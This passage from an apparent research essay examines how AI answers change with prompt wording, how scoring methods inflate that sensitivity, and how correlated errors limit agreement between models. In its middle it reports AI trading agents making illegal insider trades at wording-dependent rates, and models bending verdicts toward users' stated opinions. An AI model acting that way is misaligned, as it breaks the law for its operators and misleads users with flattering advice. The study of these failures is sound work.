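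Such checks can also test authors' claims about robustness. In five of the ten management papers, the data did not support an explicit robustness claim. One paper stated that calculating standard errors differently did not change the results, but every main specification lost significance under the alternative method. Gao and Xiao rightly do not treat such discrepancies as proof of intent, because authors can have undocumented reasons for their choices and papers change during review.

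### What readers do with alternative results

Disclosure only helps if readers use it well. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For one question, they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest estimate. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

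The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the result, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by an estimated 0.28, with an uncertainty interval from 0.15 to 0.41. People who saw several analyses also ended with beliefs closer to the median of all nine, spent over two minutes longer on the task, and reported more mental effort.

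Their stated uncertainty hardly changed, even though the analyses pointed in opposite directions. Many seem to have moved towards the middle without becoming less sure. Showing them nine analyses instead of three made little further difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative covariate or model. Readers who see only one AI analysis are therefore unlikely to think of the missing ones themselves.

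The benefit in ordinary use may be smaller, because an agent's single result will not always be the most extreme one. Moving readers towards the median also helps only if the analyses all estimate the same effect. Human experts wrote the analyses in this experiment. If agents had written them and half had adjusted for a variable like the larger reading trial's measure of pupils' confidence, the same display would have moved readers away from the true effect.

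## Answers that change with the wording of the question

Most questions people ask an AI system involve no dataset, so there are no outlier rules or control variables to vary, but the wording and context of the prompt can be varied instead. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague's mistake. They can phrase the question in several ways, put the arguments for reporting before or after those against, ask for a yes or no or for general advice, tell the story in the first or third person, and ask at the start of a conversation or in the middle of one. Each complete prompt is one specification. With three phrasings and two options for each of the other four choices, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 prompts, and running all of them is a multiverse analysis of the question. Each prompt also needs several runs, because random draws and rounding can change the answer even when the wording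 stays the same.

Even the labels on the options can change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment that asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels for the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2, a small and now old model, often reversed its choices. The original experiment had also spread the labels unevenly over the outcomes, so a model's tendency to pick one label could look like a moral preference. They concluded that the earlier claims about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

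### Changes that preserve the meaning

Rewording a question is a fair test only if the answer ought to stay the same. In *Brittlebench*, a study of exam-style questions, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a change semantics-preserving if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. This definition works for factual questions, such as the year of a treaty. A moral question has no answer key, so the definition has to refer to reasons instead. A change preserves the meaning if a judge who knows the facts given and weighs them properly would have no reason to answer differently.

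Renaming the colleague from Anna to Maria passes this test. A name can suggest a person's age or nationality, but a correct judge would ignore those too, so an answer that changed with the name would point to bias. Renaming Anna "Dr. Weber" could change the correct answer, because a doctor's mistake may endanger patients.

Swapping the order of two options normally passes as well. If the options are equally good, though, a correct judge could pick either, and the mistake is presenting the pick as a firm recommendation. Order can also carry information in a conversation, since people may save their biggest worry for last.

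Retelling the dispute from the colleague's side usually fails the test because the colleague would mention different facts, and a judge who hears only one side has reason to discount whatever flatters the narrator. The verdict on who acted wrongly should stay the same only if both versions contain the same facts.

The hardest case is adding the user's own opinion. "I think I should report it" is almost no evidence of how serious the mistake was. But someone deciding whether to move a parent into care may be the person who would otherwise provide that care, in which case their own inclination is relevant to what they should do.

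In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, changing a name in the question is usually a Type E decision, meaning the options are equivalent, while changing the narrator or adding an opinion is often Type N or Type U. Testers can ask people to check whether the variants are equivalent, but *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of questionnaires given to small open models, concedes that nobody can verify this exhaustively.

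### Everyday disputes, retold

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested several of these forks on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B), had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Another model rewrote the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all of them kept the core conflict, though a few had small flaws such as a change of tone.

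| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Added remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Different narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, a separate field for developers | 22.5% |
| No verdict requested, only the story | 55.0% |

Some verdicts would have flipped without any edits. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original posts three times, an average of 8.3% received mixed verdicts, so they attribute most of the flips after surface edits to ordinary variation between runs. This slightly understates the effect of the edits, because one new run should disagree with the majority of three earlier runs less often than three runs disagree among themselves. For GPT-4.1, surface edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, while only 3.9% of posts received mixed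 verdicts when rerun unedited. The edits probably have a real effect, but it is no more than a few percentage points.

Changing the narration has a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%. Some of these flips may not be mistakes, since a judge might reasonably trust a neutral-sounding report more than a participant's own account. But the rewritten stories kept the same conflict, and the person typing the question usually doesn't know that the choice of narrator matters.

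The added remarks sometimes backfired. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of the question about whether he was at fault, three of the four blamed him.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way a verdict is elicited matters more than anything in the story. The evidence that it matters is strong, because moving the same instructions to another field gives a correct judge no reason to change the verdict. The ranking is less certain. The last three rows of the table come from only 100 unaltered posts, chosen to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore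 contains more unsettled cases, and even so, two of its three flip rates are no higher than the rate for narration.

The 55% figure partly reflects a different question, because someone who receives only a story may respond with sympathy and advice. Of these responses, 21% contained no verdict. Another model had to infer the verdicts from the rest, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38% when the user asked for a judgement to 9% when the user only told the story, a drop too large for classification errors to explain easily.

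Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, also changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the smaller collection of posts and their variants.

### Order, length and the user's opinion

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested conversations with four newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, each with one argument for an action and one against. A scripted user presented the arguments in either order, in one message or two, and expressed support for the action, opposition to it or no opinion. The user also added one of four kinds of further remark or none. This gave 12,000 conversations per model (200 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5), or 48,000 in all. Another model rated each recommendation from −1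 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), and its ratings matched human ones exactly in 86% of a sample.

Swapping the order of the arguments reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the arguments over two messages reversed it in 10 to 24%. The recommendations tended to agree with the last argument, but on average this effect was significant only when the arguments were in separate messages.

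Two features of the experiment inflate these percentages. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so they could not subtract the reversals that an exact repeat would have produced. The dilemmas were also close calls, so a small move from just above zero to just below it counts as a reversal, much as a p-value can cross 0.05 when the evidence barely changes. The consistent tilt towards the last argument is better evidence of a real weakness than the number of reversals.

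The user's opinion had a modest average effect. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5% of the length of the scale, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. (Bertran and colleagues had likewise found modest effects when a prompt told AI analysts what to believe.) Single cases moved by as much as 1.5 points. The models' justifications also contained language that rationalized the user's view more often once the user had stated one. This is harder to excuse than the shift in the verdict, because a correct judge might give some weight to what the user wants but would say so instead of finding new merits in the user's position.

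The models passed one part of the test, because small talk about the weather left their recommendations unchanged, while a relevant new fact shifted them by up to 0.66 points on everyday dilemmas.

### An insider-trading tip in different words

When an AI agent acts on its own judgement, a change of wording can change what the agent does, as well as what the user reads. In a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), an AI agent trades stocks for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a coming merger. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, changed the scenario's names, formatting, tool names and wording, separately and together, but kept the decision and its trade-offs the same. They ran each version 300 times per model and counted how often the agent made the illegal trade.

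| Model | Gap between the highest and lowest rate of illegal trades |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 points |

All of these models are now old, and some are small. Comparing the highest rate with the lowest exaggerates the typical variation, but chance cannot explain gaps this wide, because six repeats of the original version gave rates only 3 to 10 points apart. Changing the wording had the strongest effect, and changing only a name had a weaker one. The sampling temperature also affected the results. DeepSeek's agent made the illegal trade in 5% of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53% at 0.6.

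The last three models never made the illegal trade in 27,000 runs of the altered versions. They may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognize this published scenario. Every altered version kept the structure of the original, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Libert and colleagues therefore wrote three new dilemmas and tried them on nine models, most of them newer. In one, an agent that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent at a financial company can answer a question about data policy or just send a link. Each dilemma had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, with 100 runs for every combination.

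Eight of the nine models had at least one dilemma in which two paraphrases at the same level of stakes produced rates more than 50 points apart. The gap reached 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. Their predecessors' perfect record on insider trading did not carry over to every dilemma, which fits the second explanation. However, these are different versions of the models, and the new dilemmas have two defensible answers.

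A gap of 99 points also means that the model acted in at least 99 of 100 runs with one paraphrase and in at most one with the other. Someone who repeated either prompt 100 times would have seen a stable answer and had no reason to suspect that the other wording would reverse it.

A good judge's answers must also change when the relevant facts change, and the models did better at this. As the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96% to 2%. In most cases, rates either moved steadily in one direction or stayed level as the stakes rose.

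### Questions with a right answer

Rewording does much less damage to arithmetic. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered each of 100 grade-school mathematics problems in seven ways, at five levels, which ran from mild to severe for six of the seven. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 altered problems, which suggests how often machine-made variants fail to do what they should. The table covers four models, all small or old, and shows the first level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

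| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | never | never | never | never |
| Formatting | never | never | never | never |
| Typing errors | never | never | never | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | never | never | 1 | never |
| Padding | never | never | 3 | never |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The last row may not preserve the original meaning. The sum still has the same answer, but an instruction to ignore the problem or use the wrong operation changes what the user appears to want.

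In the seventh family of changes, Golsefid made the problems unanswerable, so the right response was to point this out. The models usually flagged a missing number that was necessary to solve the problem. But when a problem had an impossible premise, three of the models flagged it in only 7 to 8% of cases and otherwise went on calculating. Phi-4-mini flagged it in 47%. A test that rewarded only unchanged behavior would have missed this failure.

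Romanou and colleagues found a similar pattern on six multiple-choice tests with stronger models. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum. Typing errors and similar noise lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language. Real users' rewordings could lower accuracy more.

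They also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers one question correctly under every wording and a second question correctly under half of them. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is between the questions and 0.125 is within them. Wording accounts for two-thirds of the variance. For most of the open models in the study, the share was about half, and for the two commercial models it was more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from differences between runs. A large share also does not mean a large loss of accuracy. A model that gets nearly every question right has little variance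 between questions, so a few answers that change with the wording can account for most of its total variance.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method rather than the model. In many tests, the software either takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer or searches the model's text for an exact phrase. If a new prompt leads the model to write "four" when the software is searching for "4", the software marks a correct answer as wrong.

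Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared such methods with a language model that read each answer and decided whether it matched the correct one. They tested seven small or old models with 12 prompt templates. When the language model did the scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test whose scoring software already recognized equivalent expressions, the two ways of scoring gave nearly the same result. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a related improvement, mostly for small open models. Scoring the best paraphrase of each multiple-choice answer, instead of only its original wording, narrowed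 performance gaps on ARC by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

Hua and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that templates have minimal effect on whether answers are correct. In their own human check, annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. On a test of graduate-level science, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses canceled out, as they did in the experiments on rounding. The stable average is reassuring for someone comparing models, but whether a person who asks a single question gets a correct answer may still depend on the template.

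The objection about scoring errors does not apply to the insider-trading results or the new dilemmas, where the software checked for one specific action, such as entering a code to stop a leak. It is stronger for the free-form advice in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, where a model had to infer the verdict. Scoring errors therefore explain much of the early evidence that prompts change benchmark scores, but little of the evidence that wording changes moral verdicts.

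### Showing the decisions behind an answer

Running 48 versions of a prompt shows whether the answer changes, but the user may still not know which assumption it depends on. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) vary the ideas instead of the wording, so their variations are meant to change the meaning. A conceptual multiverse is a tree of decisions about how to interpret an open-ended question, what to assume and what to value, with a different answer at the end of each path.

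The user first decides how to approach the question "Should we fear death?" A user who asks what death takes away may next have to decide what counts as a loss, and could conclude that the fear is justified because death takes away all the life still ahead. Starting from the experience of facing mortality could lead to a different answer, that death gives life its urgency. The user can go back and change any decision, or pick an answer and trace the decisions that led to it.

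AI agents build the tree and check it. They check, for example, whether a step could reasonably lead somewhere else, whether the user can see from an option everything the step assumes, and whether a plausible option is missing. Another agent repairs what fails. Ye and colleagues adapted the system to philosophy, poetry and the question of how an AI assistant should answer a risky request, with the help of one expert in each field. The results of the checks then matched the expert's judgment on 91% of test cases not used in the adaptation. An average philosophy tree had 60 decisions and 140 answers. Counting how many of the 140 favor a position would be as mistaken as counting specifications, since the number depends on where the agents happened to add branches.

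Ye and colleagues tested the system on 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students first developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored a tree for the same question and revised the essay. One reversed the answer, one restructured the essay around different readings of the question, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions. In the second group, students described the ideal reply to a risky request before and after using a tree. One noticed that a single doubtful assumption lay behind a set of bad replies, just as a multiverse analysis of data can trace the spread of results to one analytic choice. Four of the five poetry students said they had learned something from the trees, and none had learned anything about poetry from ChatGPT.

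One philosophy student called their tree "overwhelming", and another worried about losing sight of the original question. Every student used the ordinary method first, so some of the revisions may have come from spending more time on the question. The study relied on the students' own accounts and did not measure whether their positions became better supported.

A conceptual multiverse offers new answers, each with its assumptions stated, so it also does not show how a chatbot arrived at an ordinary reply. Someone unsure whether to report a colleague may still find these answers more useful than 48 verdicts, because they can see that the answer depends on, say, whether the mistake could happen again, and then find out whether it could.

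## Agreement between models and the need for independence

Instead of rewording a question for one model, a user can put it to several models and see whether they agree. If five models from five companies all give the same year for a treaty, most people would trust that year more than if they had asked only one. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Several routes lead to the same result.
2. The routes go wrong independently of each other.
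3. It would be a strange coincidence if they had all made the same mistake, so the result is probably true.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) illustrates the argument with bathroom scales. Someone steps on several scales from different manufacturers, and they all show 300 pounds. Any one scale could be faulty, but different scales are unlikely to have the same fault, so the person probably weighs 300 pounds. This inference depends on the scales being unlikely to share a fault, because if they all contained the same defective part, they would agree whatever the person weighed.

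### Independent lies

Philosophers of science call this way of reasoning robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins proposed it in 1966 for models of animal populations. Such models are always simplified, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He suggested building several models with the same biological core but different simplifications, and relying on the results they share.

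The standard example is a result about predators and prey. In the simplest model, the number of prey V and the number of predators P change at these rates:

change in V = gV − aVP
change in P = abVP − mP

Here g is the growth rate of the prey, a is how readily predators catch them, b is how well predators turn food into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations hold steady when V = m/(ab) and P = g/a. A pesticide that kills both species raises m and lowers g, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. The same result follows if a modeler adds a limit on the number of prey, or simulates individual animals instead of using equations.

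In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt put the argument in terms of probability. If n routes each mislead with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that all of them mislead is pⁿ. For five routes that each fail 20% of the time, this is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume independence without good evidence (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, *Robustness analysis*, 2023).

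Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's method rules out independence. If models share a core, that core may produce the result in all of them, so learning that one model gives the result makes it more likely that the next one will too. Orzack and Sober also objected that comparing models involves no new observation of the world. Houkes and colleagues explain that this matters because a result shared by all the models may be wrong if every model is wrong in some relevant way.

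*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) responded with a weaker claim, that comparing the models identifies a conditional statement: other things being equal, if predators and prey affect each other in this way, a general pesticide will favor the prey. The "if" clause makes the models' shared core an explicit part of the conclusion. Confidence in the statement comes from evidence that such equations can represent real populations. This reply doesn't help much with AI models, because nobody can write down what five language models have in common and make their answer conditional on it.

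Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, accepts that different routes to a result are seldom independent in practice but argues that their agreement can still be evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jittering in water. One possible explanation was that pollen, as living matter, moves by itself. Brown then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Both experiments used water and a microscope, so a problem with either could have misled him twice. The second experiment still helped test this explanation, because mineral powder should have stayed still if life caused the motion. Schupbach argues that a new route supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts the same result again and a rival explanation predicts a different one. Later experiments eliminated other rivals and left Einstein's explanation,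 that molecules in the water were hitting the particles.

On Schupbach's account, a sixth model is worth consulting about the treaty if its answer could help distinguish between rival explanations for the five matching answers. The year may be correct, or all five models may have learned the wrong year from a widely copied web page. A sixth model that learned from the same web would probably give the same year in either case. A scan of the signed treaty would show which explanation is right.

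In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) doubts that Schupbach's account extends from experiments to theoretical models. Molecules can explain why Brown's powder moved. But if several epidemic models predict that a measure will eradicate a disease, the measure's real success cannot by itself explain why the models agree. The explanation also requires that the models be good enough to detect whether the measure works. Harris argues that the account does not apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the world, as epidemic models often do.

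Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* takes the opposite view and treats a model's output as the same kind of evidence as an instrument reading. It matters whether the outputs tend to be wrong together, and the fact that the models make conflicting assumptions doesn't settle this. Newtonian physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both predict many events very accurately. Lehtinen's forthcoming *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* also applies the same rules to experiments and models, but adds that agreement between models needs further links to evidence before it can confirm anything about the world.

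For some questions, the true answer influenced the text that language models learned from. If models agree on the year of a treaty, the true year can explain why, because somebody recorded it and the record was included in that text. A mistake in a widely copied record would explain the agreement just as well. For a practical judgement, such as whether to move a parent into care, it is less clear what agreement between models would be evidence of.

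### Five models that agree

Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. All five say yes. Each of these answers is four times as probable if yes is correct (0.8) as if no is correct (0.2). When errors are independent, such factors multiply, as Stegenga and Menon (2017) show in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. The odds in favor of yes are then

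4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that 30% of the time a shared cause, such as a web page all the models learned from, fixes all five answers. The shared cause is itself right 80% of the time, so each model is exactly as accurate as before. In the other 70% of cases the models still err independently. The probability of five yes answers is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8⁵ = 0.469 if yes is correct, and
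0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.060 if no is correct.

The odds fall to 0.469/0.060, or about 8 to 1. The chance that the unanimous answer is wrong rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 9. One model alone would give odds of 4 to 1, so adding the other four only doubles the odds.

More models do not help, as the same calculation shows for larger groups.

| Models, all in agreement | Odds if errors are independent | Odds with the shared cause |
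|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 10 | about 1 million to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |

The last column falls because unanimity is evidence of a shared cause. Twenty independent models that are each wrong a fifth of the time would all agree in only about 1% of cases. When all twenty do agree, there is a 97% chance that the shared cause produced their answers, in which case the twenty answers provide no more evidence than one.

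### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarize shared error is the effective number of votes. If n voters' errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the number of independent voters whose average error would vary as much from question to question as the group's does. Every vote counts in full when the correlation is 0, but the whole group counts as a single vote when it is 1, because the voters always err together. The correlation in the shared-cause example is 0.3, so the five models are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 2.3 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/r, which is 3.3. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, found a more extreme case. Three supposedly independent model calls had an error correlation of 0.96, which makes them worth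 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that independent errors would have given.

The effective number of votes describes only how sharply the share of votes concentrates, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, so it doesn't determine how far to trust a unanimous answer. The number is based on correlations between pairs of models, and Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these don't determine how often a whole group fails at once. In the shared-cause example, all five models are wrong together on 6.0% of questions. Suppose instead that questions range gradually from easy to hard for all the models, as *Unanimously Bullish* assumes, with the same 80% accuracy and 0.3 correlation. Then all five are wrong on only 2.3% of questions, and a unanimous yes gives odds of about 23 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

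Shared causes can also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. The majority of five independent models of this quality would be right 94% of the time, and the majority of a very large number would almost never be wrong. With the shared cause, the majority of five is right 90% of the time, and adding models cannot raise this above 94%, because the shared answer is wrong in 6% of all cases (0.3 × 0.2). According to *Odds Law*, a large enough committee will still reach the truth if shared influences make questions harder but never push the models' average accuracy on a question below 50%.

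Anyone who knows the error patterns of a committee's members can at least adjust its voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then used it to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one are not equally harmful.

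### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

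Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence of shared training, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even people who have never met fall for the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, especially among accurate models, which would agree on the correct option that the key marks wrong. These explanations affect conclusions about the models' training, but they matter less to someone counting votes, since a tempting wrong option misleads a majority whether or not its members had the same training.

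Two studies tested majority votes directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models, all now old, from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
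|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the first set, the average correlation between Kohli's models was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have been about 0.02%. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on sentences where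 at least 80% of the people agreed.

The last column of the table makes relying on a single model look better than it is, because identifying the best model requires knowing the correct answers. On Colombian law, the majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten percentage points above their average, so a user who didn't know which model to trust would have gained from it. Correlated errors were only one reason the vote lost to the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another was that every vote counted equally, so weak models, the weakest of which scored only 57.7%, could outvote strong ones.

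Shared mistakes were nevertheless common. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. The 98.4% does not support this, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

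Newer models also fail on the same problems. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on free-response mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no system that selects one of their answers can be right on those 17 problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted a rate of 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen found that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that adding more of them does little by itself.

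Asking one model repeatedly adds even less independent evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about as much as 1.65. Repetition averages out the random part of an error, but most of the error was the same every time. Models can also reach agreement without becoming more accurate. Three rounds of discussion between the models reduced the spread of estimates within a group by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may share less error on such questions.

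### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Measuring the correlation between models' errors requires knowing the right answers, but people usually consult several models because they don't know those answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) introduces a check that needs no answer key. It uses pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false.

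Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the check exposes the mistake. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so they don't reveal that it is wrong. The check therefore gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, and it finds the fewest in models that rarely contradict themselves.

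Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of very different sizes on five datasets. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove at least 11% false without an answer key. These shares would be lower in ordinary use, because half of the test claims were false by design.

They also trained a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one true and one false claim that two models had both accepted, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kinds of data it had been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%. That is too weak to rule out a shared error in an individual answer, but it could help a reviewer decide which answers to examine first.

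The same study explains why a more diverse pair of models isn't always safer. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A second model's accuracy can matter more than its independence from the first. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims. If the second accepts 5% and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 2.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If the second instead accepts 20% and the correlation is 0.1, that share rises to 3.2%.

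### Routes that can fail differently

Choosing models from different companies is the easiest way to look for independence, but it achieves little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often across families (8.9% of cases) as within them (9.8%). With a second way of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

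New information helps more than another model does. One of the five legal questions that all 15 models missed was about a specific resolution that the prompt did not include. A sixteenth model would have had the same problem, but supplying the resolution would have addressed it. In the treaty example, the equivalent is checking the signed document or an archive that did not copy the treaty's date from the web.

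A different method can also expose a shared mistake. Houkes and colleagues distinguish between changing a number in a model, changing its assumptions, and switching to another modeling technique. They consider the last to have the strongest claim to independence. Rewording a prompt is closer to changing a number than to switching techniques. Substituting a solution back into its equations is a different method from solving them, and it catches a wrong solution no matter how many models propose it.

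Using a program for the calculations avoids the arithmetic slips a language model might make, but the model still decides what to calculate. If five AI analysts all adjust the larger reading trial for the pupils' confidence, their programs will all correctly compute an effect of about −0.5 points, although the course adds 4. AI analysts could plausibly all make the same choice, since those in the finance study took fewer analysis paths than the human teams.

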